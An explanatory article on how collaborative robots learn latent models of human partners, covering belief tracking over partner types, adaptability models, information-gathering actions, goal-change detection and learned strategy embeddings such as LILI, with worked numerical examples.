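# How robots learn latent models of their human partners and use them to adapt

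## What the robot is trying to infer about its partner

Human-robot collaboration is the study of robots that share a task with a person, such as carrying a table or assembling parts. The robot sees what the person does but rarely why, so it is often given a latent model of its partner. A latent variable is one that cannot be observed directly and must be inferred, in this case from the partner's behaviour. The robot compresses its past encounters with the person into this variable, often just a few numbers, and uses it to choose its next action. Roboticists usually describe the variable, written z, as the partner's strategy, meaning the high-level plan that determines how the partner acts during one bounded encounter, or interaction. The partner may be a person or a simulated agent that stands in for one during training.

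What z represents is less clear. The robot might be estimating what the person wants, or it might be predicting what will happen to the robot itself, which is a more modest and sometimes easier task. Words like "intent" and "preference" appear in the literature for both.

### Building towers with a robot arm

In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) studied a simple task in which a person sits across a table from a Fetch, a research robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each has a row of the same five coloured blocks. In every interaction, the person picks one block for their tower, and then the robot picks one for its own. (To keep the sessions short, both only indicated their block and didn't build the tower.) The robot's reward rises as its gripper gets closer to the block the person chose, so it does best by matching their choice. It also earns a bonus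 when the person picks the block on their far right, which the robot's arm can reach most easily.

The robot never learns which block the person picked. All it has is its own positions, its own movements and the rewards that followed.

People complicate this learning problem by reacting to the robot instead of always building the same tower. In one of Parekh and Losey's examples, a competitive person switches to orange after noticing that the robot almost always takes green. A collaborative person might start taking green to help, while a third person ignores the robot. The robot's habit of taking green therefore changes the behaviour that the habit was supposed to fit.

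### One orange block, four explanations

Suppose the person picks the orange block. The obvious explanation is that they like orange or want an orange tower. If so, they should still pick it even if the robot's behaviour and the layout of the table change considerably.

A person may also choose an action to accommodate the robot, based on what it did last time, rather than because they prefer that action. Two papers treat this tendency to accommodate as a separate hidden variable. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) defines adaptability as a person's willingness to adopt a new strategy that the robot demonstrates, and models it separately from their initial preference. In its table-carrying task, the robot infers how adaptable the person is, then either moves the table the way they first wanted or guides them toward the opposite direction. Two people can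 therefore end up turning the table the same way even though only one of them wanted to. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the robot likewise estimates both the person's adaptability and the mode in which they are currently doing the task.

A third possibility is that the person's arm is tired. The orange block may be the nearest one, and a person who prefers the purple block may stop reaching for it after twenty rounds. The choice then reflects ability, meaning what the person can comfortably do now, and it would change if someone moved the blocks.

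Finally, the person's choice may depend on what they expect the robot to do. Someone who takes orange may expect the robot to go for green and want to avoid it, or expect it to go for orange and want to match it. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing both what the person expects and what they want. A robot can also change such beliefs. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) models a cooking task, including what the person knows of the situation. The robot cannot observe which subtask the person intends to do next, so it keeps a probability for each candidate. It can choose actions that update the person's knowledge and thereby influence which subtask they choose.

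Real choices probably mix these causes. All four lead to the same orange block and, if the robot moves the same way, to the same rewards for it.

### States, actions and hidden variables

The standard model of a robot's decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state s describes the situation at one moment; in the tower task it is the position of the gripper. An action a is something the robot can do, here a small movement of the gripper. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′, and the reward function R(s, a) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

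That assumption fails for a robot facing a person, because the next reward depends on a choice the robot cannot see. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) repairs it. As *How to be Helpful?* (2017) sets it out for human-robot collaboration, the robot no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), and it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The policy then maps beliefs to actions. Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

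b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The robot uses the transition function to project its old belief forward, weights each candidate state by how well it explains the observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

In the tower task, the robot infers which block is the person's from the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blocks lie along a line at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and that the reward is minus the distance from the gripper to the person's block, leaving out the bonus. The robot starts by giving each block a probability of one fifth. With the gripper at 20, it receives a reward of −10, so the person's block must be at 10 or 30, with equal probability. It then moves the gripper to 25 and receives −5, which leaves only the block at 30. If the gripper had stayed at 20, the two blocks would have remained equally likely. *How to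 be Helpful?* makes the general point that an action can be worth taking for the information alone.

In Parekh and Losey's study, the robot received its rewards at the end of each interaction. Those rewards are enough to calculate which block the person took last time, but the robot still has to predict which one they will take next. The calculation also doesn't explain why they took the block at 30.

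#### Hiding only part of the state

Beliefs over large state spaces are expensive to compute with, and in many shared tasks the robot can see almost everything except the person's mind. The mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) takes advantage of this by splitting the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, let x be the current step of the task and y the person's type, one member of a short list of kinds of partner. The belief then covers y alone:

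b′(y′) ∝ O(o | x′, y′, a) · Σᵧ T(x′ | x, y, a) · T(y′ | x, y, a, x′) · b(y)

Inferring only the partner's type can greatly simplify the robot's belief. In one task, a robot held and turned a big box while a person refinished two of its sides. The model had 2,000 states, but the person's type had only two values, left side first or right side first, so a single probability described the robot's whole belief.

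The designer chooses what the hidden variable y represents, and the mathematics doesn't limit the choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues define y as the person's preference over the robot's actions, and point out that earlier models used the hidden variable for the person's intentions about their own actions. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the hidden variables of a MOMDP are the person's adaptability and mode. The same update rule works for all of these.

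#### Hiding a parameter

Another way to simplify a POMDP is to assume that the hidden state stays fixed for a while. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) were thinking of physical objects. An agent that has swung several bats should adapt quickly to a new one, because bats differ in only a few parameters, such as length and weight. Their hidden-parameter MDP describes a family of related tasks, and a parameter vector θ is drawn at random at the start of each. They note two ways in which this model is more restrictive than a POMDP. Once θ is known, each task is an ordinary MDP, and θ does not change during a task, so the agent has no hidden dynamics to track.

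In the 2013 version θ affected only the transitions, and the reward function was the same for every task (the agent always wants to swing the bat). *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) extended the hidden parameter to rewards. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, then put another agent's strategy in the parameter's place, and Parekh and Losey took over the same form. During interaction i the robot faces

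T(s′ | s, a, zᵢ) and R(s, zᵢ)

with zᵢ constant from the first timestep to the last. Between interactions the strategy may change:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the robot's record of states, actions and rewards from interaction i, and f, the strategy dynamics, is the rule by which the partner moves from one strategy to the next. For a collaborative block-stacker, f returns whichever block the robot took last. Parekh and Losey allow f to differ between people and to change over time within one person. Letting the parameter θ shift between episodes has since become a standard extension. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes it alongside the basic form, with θ affecting both transitions and rewards.

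Assuming that a partner's strategy stays the same for a whole interaction seems harmless when the task is picking up one block. It is a stronger assumption for a lane merge, since a driver can change their mind halfway.

R(s, z) is the robot's reward, not the person's. In the tower task, the person's choice of block does not affect how the gripper moves. It only determines which block the robot is rewarded for approaching, so z needs to encode only where that block is. R(s, z) does not measure whether the person is pleased with the block.

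### From choices to wants

To get from what people do to what they want, one needs an assumption about how wants produce choices. Parekh and Losey mention a line of earlier work that treats the person as noisily optimising a reward of their own, calculated from known features such as a goal position. The usual form of this assumption is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, choice rule. If U(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability that they choose it is

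P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β, zero or greater, sets how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option.

Suppose a person choosing among three blocks values orange at 2, green at 1 and purple at 0. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so under the rule the person picks orange 67% of the time, green 24% and purple 9%. With β = 3, orange rises to 95%. A robot can also use the rule to infer a person's values from their choices. If it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to have these values or the reverse, with purple at 2 and orange at 0, then seeing one orange choice at β = 1 raises the probability that the person prefers orange to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or about 88%.

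U combines how much a person likes a block with the effort of reaching for it, so people with different preferences can have the same U. Suppose a second person likes all three blocks equally, at 2 each, but has a sore shoulder, so the effort of reaching is 0 for orange, 1 for green and 2 for purple. Subtracting effort from liking again gives 2, 1 and 0. The two people have identical choice probabilities, so the robot could not tell them apart however many more choices it saw at the same table. Someone would have to change the table, for instance by swapping the orange and purple blocks. β is ambiguous in a similar way. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling every value, so the robot cannot tell from choices among this one set of options whether a person cares a lot or chooses carefully.

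### Predictive states and preference estimates

For many purposes, the robot doesn't need to infer the person's values. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) showed how to summarise the past using only predictions about what would happen next. Each prediction is about a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations such as "reach for orange, then see a match". The prediction is the probability that the test's observations occur if the robot takes the test's actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test.

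Littman and colleagues give the example of a system with five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the system one step left or right at random, a "reset" sends it to the far right, and the observation is 1 only if it was already at the far right when reset. Just after a reset, a second reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it then falls towards 0.2. A POMDP would track this with a belief over the five positions. Littman and colleagues instead use two tests that don't refer to positions. The first is the probability of a 1 on resetting now, and the second is the probability of a 1 on floating once and then resetting. They also proved that any system a finite POMDP can model has a linear predictive representation with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive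 State Representations* (2021) describes these models as having no notion of a latent state.

Littman and colleagues dealt only with prediction and did not treat reward separately from other observations. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) worked out what a summary of the past needs for good decisions. They call such a summary an information state. Given the summary and the next action, the rest of the history must add nothing to the prediction of either the expected reward or the summary's next value. The POMDP belief meets both conditions, and so, trivially, does the complete history.

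In one of their examples, the state has two components, and neither the reward nor the future of the first component depends on the second. The first component alone is then an information state, so the robot can discard the second without losing any reward. A person's reasons for choosing orange are such a second component if they make no difference to the robot's future rewards.

Subramanian and colleagues also showed that the conditions need only hold approximately. At each step, let ε be the largest error in the expected reward and δ the largest error in predicting the next summary. Then the policy's total reward is at most 2α below that of the best policy that uses the whole history. Here α is the sum, over the remaining steps, of ε plus δ times a factor for how sharply future value varies with the summary. The guarantee requires the errors to stay small for every possible history and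 action, which training a network with only a few kinds of partner does not ensure.

Here, a predictive state is a summary of history that suffices to forecast future observations and rewards, with no claim about what anyone wants. A preference estimate is inferred, and is meant to rank outcomes as the partner would, including outcomes that have not yet occurred. The robot can use the same predictive state for the orange-lover and the person with the sore shoulder, at least while the table stays as it is, but it needs a different preference estimate for each. Conversely, if two people both love orange but one is fresh and the other exhausted, the robot needs different forecasts for them even though they share a preference.

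Predicting what people do and inferring what they want should arguably converge. People's wants help determine what they do, so a variable that could predict a person's behaviour in every situation, including with new blocks and a robot that behaves in new ways, would have to contain a good deal of information about their wants. The argument depends heavily on the variable working in every situation. Parekh and Losey trained the tower-building robot beforehand with three simulated partners: one took the block farthest from the robot's last choice, one copied that choice, and one cycled through the blocks regardless. None of the three had a favourite colour, so the training data contained no colour preference for z to represent. The experimenters then asked real participants to settle on a way of choosing blocks and stick to it, and recorded which blocks they picked.

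The names of some methods suggest that the robot infers its partner's intent. Xie and colleagues called theirs LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent, and Parekh and Losey called theirs RILI, for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the LILI team equates the latent strategy with the other agent's "underlying intent", but explains that the robot infers it from the dynamics and rewards it experiences itself. In their paper, they state that the robot learns to influence the other agent without recovering that agent's reward function. Nikolaidis and colleagues come closer to inferring preferences because they learn a separate reward function for each type of person, though they find the types by clustering sequences of actions. With any of these methods, a robot that reaches for the orange block at the right moment could be estimating what the person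 wants or only predicting what will happen to the robot.

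## Tracking a belief over a fixed set of human types

A simple way to model a partner is to assume that people come in a few types and work out which type the partner is. The designers list the types, by hand or by clustering recordings of people doing the task, and fit a behaviour model to each. This model gives the probability of each action a person of that type might take. During the task, the robot updates its belief over the types by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts, and it picks the action that does best on average under that belief.

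Suppose the tower-building robot allows for two types. An accommodating partner matches the robot, by taking the block it took last time, with probability 0.8. A partner who is set on their own choice matches it with probability 0.3. The robot, which can tell from its rewards whether they matched, starts with an even belief and then sees a match, another match and a mismatch. For each type, the prior times the probability of those three observations is

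accommodating: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0640

set on own choice: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315

Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.67 and 0.33. The belief in "accommodating" rises to 0.73 after the first match and 0.88 after the second, then drops to 0.67 after the mismatch. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a mismatch followed by two matches would have led to the same final belief.

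The robot should plan with its whole belief, because considering only the most likely type can lead it to choose the wrong action. Suppose that reaching early for its previous block gives the robot a reward of 1 if the person takes the same block as before and −2 if they don't, while waiting gives 0. If the robot were certain that the person was accommodating, it would reach, because the expected reward would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Under its actual belief, the chance that the person takes the same block is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.635. The expected reward from reaching is then about −0.1, so the robot should wait. A full POMDP planner would compare the actions over several steps instead of one.

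How much a robot can gain from inferring a person's type depends on how much people differ. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured the possible gain in simulated freeway lane changes. They compared a planner that knew every driver's internal state, such as aggressiveness, with one that assumed all drivers were alike. The first planner performed significantly better. The gap is the most that inference could add, because inference can at best recover the drivers' true states.

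### Clustering people into types

Nikolaidis and colleagues (2014) found types automatically in a task where a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Eighteen people each gave three demonstrations in which they swapped roles with the robot to show it how they would like it to drill. The algorithm represents each type as a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. It starts with random tables and assigns each recorded sequence of actions to the table that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no sequence changes tables.

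This procedure needs to know how many types there are. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 10 and penalised the larger ones, using the Bayesian information criterion:

score = log-likelihood − (K/2) · log n

Here n is the number of data points and K is the number of free parameters, which is k·|A|·(|A| − 1) for k types and |A| possible actions. With seven actions and 54 sequences, each extra type would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 84 to offset the penalty for its added parameters.

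The algorithm found two types. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before the robot drilled any, and "efficient" people wanted it to drill each screw as soon as they had placed it. For people left out of the training data, the assignments matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The two groups were far apart, though, so this was a fairly easy test.

Each type then needs a reward function. The team used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good policy. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of state features and adjusted the weights until the resulting policies accumulated about as much of each feature as the demonstrators had. Pooling people's demonstrations in this way made the robot more robust. Its reward hardly changed as a simulated person placed screws at random more often. With cross-training,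 an earlier method that learns from one person's demonstrations alone, the reward fell as that person strayed from them.

*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger experiment in which the robot positioned a box while a person refinished one side of it. Demonstrations from 15 people gave four types, which differed in whether the robot moved the box left or right and whether it tilted and lowered the box. The robot's MOMDP combined these four types with 726 box positions. Another 36 people then worked with the robot in three ways: directing it by voice, letting it follow a policy based on reward functions hand-written by an expert, and letting it follow one based on reward functions learned from the demonstrations. The analysis covered 30 of the 36.

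Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used either automatic policy than when they directed it themselves. They also found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this is because the expert had grouped people by where they ended up standing, while the algorithm grouped them by the whole sequence of actions.

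The gains in speed were less clear. People took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned policy, 107.4 when directing the robot by voice and 111.4 with the expert's policy, but these differences were not statistically significant. Directing the robot was faster when the person stood at the far left, where a few spoken commands brought the box into place, but the learned policy was faster at the far right. Times also varied much less with the learned policy, with a standard deviation of about 8 seconds against 33 when directing the robot, which matters when planning a factory's schedule.

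In this experiment, the hidden variable that Nikolaidis and colleagues call a preference at least partly reflected the instructions participants received. The experimenters told them which of four positions to stand in and which side of the box to refinish. Every participant worked from all four positions, and the box position they preferred depended on where they stood, so one person could count as several types in a single session. The type helped the robot put the box in a convenient place, but whether the box moved left or right depended on the instructions rather than personal taste.

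### Adaptability as the hidden variable

A type can also be a point on a scale. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe a person by a single number α, their adaptability. In the table-carrying task, the person and the robot each try to turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise, and it moves only if they agree. Each direction is a mode, or way of completing the task. When their modes differ, the person switches to the robot's with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. This is the bounded-memory adaptation model, named for its assumption that people consider only the last k steps when deciding what to do.

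The robot considers five values of α, the probability that the person gives way: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it starts with equal belief in each, it expects the person to give way with probability 0.5. A refusal has probability 1 − α, so after one refusal the beliefs become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the probability that the person gives way next time falls to 0.25. After a second refusal it is 0.17. This calculation leaves out the small chance of a random action that the published model includes. When the robot decides whether to keep insisting, it weighs the probability that the person will give way against the penalty for the table not moving, which makes it one of the planners that also try to change the partner.

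In an online experiment, 69 participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The experimenters kept only those who initially preferred the worse direction, which leaves the robot's sensors facing away from the door. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people changed to the better direction, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned their preference through cross-training. People rated the adaptive robot's performance as no worse than the cross-trained robot's. They also rated it more trustworthy than a robot that never gave way, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

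Two further experiments tested whether adaptability is a stable trait. In the first, 43 people did the table task in two parts, and the robot reset its belief in between. Everyone who had adapted in the first part did so again, while only 13% of those who had refused adapted in the second, even though their trust in the robot had grown. In the second experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had refused to adapt in the table task, 79% refused again in the hallway. But only half of those who had adapted did so again, and adaptability in the table task explained about 12% of the variation in adaptability in the hallway.

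The participants' comments suggest why α did not carry over well. Several who stood firm in the hallway wrote that the robot had given way over the table, so they expected it to do so again. Others wrote that they were on the correct side and that people should walk on the right. A person's α therefore seems to depend on their belief about the robot and on social custom, as well as on how accommodating they generally are.

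Whether a person adapts to the robot also depends on how the robot communicates its preferred action. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added a second hidden variable, compliance, which is the probability that a person follows a spoken command. All the participants in their online study changed direction when the robot could tell them which way to turn the table, compared with 60% when it could only act. A vaguer statement, that the robot thought it knew the best way, had no similar effect, and participants doubted it.

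### Acting to find out

An adaptive robot learns about the person when the two disagree, but it could also look for chances to learn. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that does this. It might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there is paying attention, since an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not.

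To plan such a move, the car needs a measure of how uncertain it is. Sadigh and colleagues use the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ), where φ is the driver's internal state. Entropy is highest when all states are equally likely and falls to zero when the car is sure. At each step, the car looks for actions that maximise

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r

where r is the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for getting too close to other cars, and λ sets how much driving well counts against learning. The car predicts how each kind of driver would respond to a planned manoeuvre, works out what it would then believe, and replans after every step.

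The same calculation works for the tower task, where the robot has to act in a way that the types would respond to differently if it is to learn about its partner. Suppose the robot thinks its partner is equally likely to be accommodating or set on their own choice, which gives an entropy of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), and the person's favourite block is orange. If the robot takes orange, both types are likely to take orange next time, say with probability 0.9, so the robot learns nothing from their choice. If it takes green, an accommodating partner would take green next time with probability 0.8, and the other type with probability 0.3. Seeing the person take green would then raise the belief in "accommodating" to 0.73, and seeing them take another colour would lower it to 0.22. On average, this reduces the entropy by 0.19 bits.

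Sadigh and colleagues tested the car with eight drivers in a driving simulator. The car probed them by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them, or inching into an intersection. In some runs the drivers watched the road, and in others the experimenters had them play a phone game. Compared with a car that only observed, the probing car gave a higher probability to "attentive" when drivers were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted. It also backed off when it inferred distraction, for instance by returning to its own lane. Averaged over both cars, the probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so the typical belief was still far from certain.

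The behaviour models in this study show that a reward function can predict what people do without accurately describing what they want. The team learned a general driver's reward function from demonstrations, then made a "distracted" version by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. This version predicts distracted driving well enough for the car's purposes, but it would be a bad estimate of the drivers' preferences, since people playing with their phones presumably want to avoid a crash as much as anyone.

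Sadigh and colleagues also assume that φ stays constant, but they acknowledge that probing might change it, since a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car keeps cutting in. They did not test whether people would tolerate being probed.

### When the person changes their goal

People often change their minds halfway through a task. If the robot assumes that a person's type or goal is constant, its belief will still include evidence about the plan they dropped. Designers can help a Bayesian belief recover by including some chance of a switch at every step. The robot must still work out which earlier actions are relevant to the new goal, since someone who chopped vegetables for a salad may now need them for a stew.

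*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses how a robot can detect that a person has changed their goal, in a kitchen where the two take turns. The robot has a goal bank of 30 recipes and a policy bank of action sequences for making them. It keeps several candidate subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to one recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. If any subset still fits a sequence in the policy bank, the robot continues as before. If none does, it infers that the person has changed their goal.

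Suppose the person has fetched berries and lettuce and now reaches for chocolate, and that no recipe uses both lettuce and chocolate. The robot detects a change and goes back over the earlier actions, discarding those that appear in the fewest recipes first, until the rest fit with the chocolate. Here it would drop the lettuce and keep the berries, if some recipe combines berries with chocolate. In the experiments, it kept up to three of these reconstructed sequences of actions at a time.

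The robot then chooses an action that is useful and also likely to reveal the new goal. It counts how many of the still plausible recipes each action would serve, looks three steps ahead, and favors doing the widely useful actions itself. This helps reveal the goal because no action can happen twice in this kitchen. Once the robot has fetched the yogurt that three recipes need, the person has to do something more specific, such as fetching the oats that only one of them uses. Ghose and colleagues call these differentiating actions.

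They simulated all 870 ordered pairs of a first and second recipe, with partners who kept to one goal, switched once, or switched once and also made mistakes at 10% of steps. When partners switched, the method identified the new goal sooner and needed fewer extra steps than the three comparison methods. One of these, a Bayesian filter that allows for switches, relies on recent actions and has no means of drawing out informative ones. Another, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' information gathering method, was designed for a constant internal state and often missed the change. When partners kept to one goal, the new method and the Bayesian filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task.

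The test on a physical robot was much smaller, with one of the researchers as the partner. The researcher began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot quickly detected the change and fetched oatmeal, while the Bayesian filter did not detect it until the final step.

The method requires the person's goal to be in the bank, a limitation that Ghose and colleagues list along with strict turn-taking and the rule against repeating an action. Because the robot treats actions that fit no recipe as a change of goal, it would presumably mistake a person consistently following a recipe outside the bank's thirty for someone who kept changing their mind.

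### When the right type is missing

A belief over types can strongly favour one type even if none of the types is right. Suppose a person in the tower task strictly alternates between matching the robot and not matching it, so they are neither accommodating nor set on their own choice. Over each pair of interactions, the "accommodating" model gives what happened a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the "set on own choice" model gives it 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "set on own choice" by 1.31. After 20 interactions the odds are about 15 to 1, so the robot assigns a probability of 94% to a type that doesn't describe the person. After 40 interactions the probability is 99.6%.

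Bayes' rule has worked correctly here. It compares the types on the list with one another, and "set on own choice" fits the person's behavior less badly than the other type. But the robot's forecasts are poor. If the person began with a match, they will certainly match in the twenty-first interaction, but the robot gives that a probability of about 0.33.

Something similar happened with real people in a pilot study for the bounded-memory model. Nikolaidis and colleagues first set the model's memory length, k, to one step. In 23% of the 30 cases, the person and the robot kept swapping directions. A person might start anticlockwise, try clockwise to suit the robot, and then go back to anticlockwise. By then the robot had just tried anticlockwise itself, so it interpreted the person's return as following its lead and inferred that a stubborn person was adaptable. Some participants were strongly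 dissatisfied with the robot. Extending the memory to three steps corrected the error in this task but enlarged the state space.

A robot can check for a missing type using the predictive likelihood, the probability that its model gave to what the person actually did. For the alternating partner, the "set on own choice" model scores √0.21, or about 0.46 per interaction as a geometric mean. Predicting by coin toss would score 0.5, and the model would score about 0.54 on average for a person who fitted the type. The robot can detect this shortfall even as its belief approaches certainty. However, twenty interactions provide limited evidence. Someone who truly matches 30% of the time has about a 5% chance of matching at least ten times in 20, which would give a score at least as bad.

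The robot can also include a "none of these" type in its list. For example, this type might assign matches and mismatches a probability of 0.5 each and start with a belief of 0.1, leaving 0.45 for each of the other two types. The belief in "none of these" then reaches 0.54 after 20 interactions with the alternating partner and 0.88 after 40. A larger initial belief would help the robot recognize sooner that a partner fits none of the listed types, but it would also make the robot quicker to rule out those types when a partner who does fit one behaves unusually for a day.

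Neither check would detect the alternation, because both use only the number of matches and ignore their order. Over 20 interactions, the alternating partner switches at all 19 opportunities. A person who independently matched 30% of the time would do this in about one in three million runs of 20. A behaviour model that included the person's previous choice could represent the pattern and would soon predict it almost perfectly. Until the robot has such a model, it can conclude from "none of these" only that it should stop relying on its types. In the earlier example, where a wrong reach carries a penalty of 2, it would do better to wait.

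## Learning a strategy embedding from the robot's own experience

A designer who lists types of people has to decide in advance which differences between them matter. A robot can instead learn these differences from its own experience. A neural network called an encoder compresses one interaction into an embedding, a short vector of real numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses the vector to predict data, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction errors. Nobody has to label the partner's behaviour, but the robot needs many interactions to train on, and the numbers in the embedding have no predefined meanings.

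LILI (Xie et al., 2020) learns such a vector for the partner's strategy z using only τ, the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards.

### How LILI learns

The encoder takes the record of the last interaction and returns eight numbers that represent the strategy the partner will use next. It therefore has to learn how the partner changes as well as what they just did. Xie and colleagues do not give the encoder the previous strategy, because the record usually reveals it, as the rewards do in the tower task.

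The decoder receives the eight numbers along with the robot's state and action at some moment in the next interaction. It returns a probability distribution over the robot's next state and its reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = encoder(τᵢ₋₁)

Here i runs over interactions from the second onwards, and t over the timesteps in each. The states and rewards come from interaction i, but the vector comes from interaction i − 1.

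In the earlier example, the blocks sit in a row from 0 to 40 centimetres, and the reward is minus the distance to the person's block. If the person always copies the robot's last choice and the robot takes the block at 30, the person takes that one next. If the robot now moves its gripper to 10, its reward is −20. With an uninformative vector and a person equally likely to choose any of the five blocks, the decoder's best prediction at that position would be −14, the average over the blocks, with a mean squared error of 104. If the vector indicates the person's next block, the error falls to zero. Training therefore favours an encoder that includes the robot's last stopping position in the vector. For a partner who cycles through the blocks regardless of the robot, the encoder would have to infer the person's last block and move one step along the row.

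The policy takes the vector as an input alongside the robot's state, so the robot can reach for a different block when the vector changes. Xie and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its critic estimates the total future reward that follows an action. The policy, called the actor, shifts towards actions with high estimates but keeps some randomness in its choices.

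The robot starts with a vector of zeros and completes one interaction. It stores that interaction, then repeatedly draws batches of consecutive interaction pairs from everything it has stored. It uses each batch to update the critic, the actor, the encoder and the decoder. It then encodes the latest interaction to get the vector for the next one, and repeats the process.

The encoder is updated to reduce the critic's error as well as the decoder's, so its vector must also help the robot estimate its own long-term reward. This can require more information than predicting the next interaction. Suppose the person will take green after either of two past interactions, but will then stay with green after the first and move to orange after the second. If the encoder gave both past interactions the same vector, the decoder would do equally well because the robot's next rewards are the same, but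 the critic would do worse because the later rewards differ.

An information state, as Subramanian and colleagues define it, must predict its own next value as well as the reward. LILI has no separate training term for predicting the next value. The critic's error can supply the missing information, but only where that information affects the robot's reward.

#### Reward across interactions

LILI has no special reward for influence. The robot learns to influence its partner because the policy maximises

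Σᵢ γⁱ · E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ]

which is the discounted reward summed over all interactions. Xie and colleagues also trained a variant called LILI (no influence), whose policy maximises only the reward in the current interaction. It anticipates the partner's next strategy but has no reason to change the one after that.

The influence objective can change the robot's behavior in the tower task if the robot earns a bonus of, say, 20 whenever the person takes the block at 40. Suppose the person copies the robot and is about to take the block at 10. Without the influence objective, the robot also goes to 10 for a reward of 0, and the person stays there from then on. With it, the robot can go to 40 instead. Its reward is −30 in that interaction, but the person then takes the block at 40, and the robot earns 20 in each later interaction. With γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward exceeds 0 after two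 more interactions, because −30 + 18 + 16.2 = 4.2.

### Holding a target near the start

Xie and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the robot is a point on a plane and its partner is a hidden target on a circle. The robot always starts from the same off-centre position, closest to the top of the circle, and has 50 timesteps to approach the target. It loses more reward the farther it is from the target. If it finishes inside the circle, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) clockwise before the next interaction. If it finishes outside, the target moves the same distance counterclockwise.

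SAC, which has no latent variable, learned to go to the centre every time. This is sensible for a robot that cannot predict the target, because on a circle of radius 1 the centre is always 1 away from the target, while a point on the circle is 1.27 away on average if the target is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. LILI (no influence) predicted where the target would be and reached it, however far the target had moved. The full version deliberately stopped short of the target or went past it.

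Suppose the target is at the top of the circle and the robot finishes inside the circle. The target moves one step clockwise, and the robot can bring it back by finishing outside next time. By alternating, the robot keeps the target near the robot's starting point. If the robot always finished just inside, the target would go round the whole circle about once every 31 interactions. If the circle had a radius of 1 and the robot started 0.5 above the centre, the target's average distance from that starting point would then be 1.06, compared with about 0.51 if the robot alternated.

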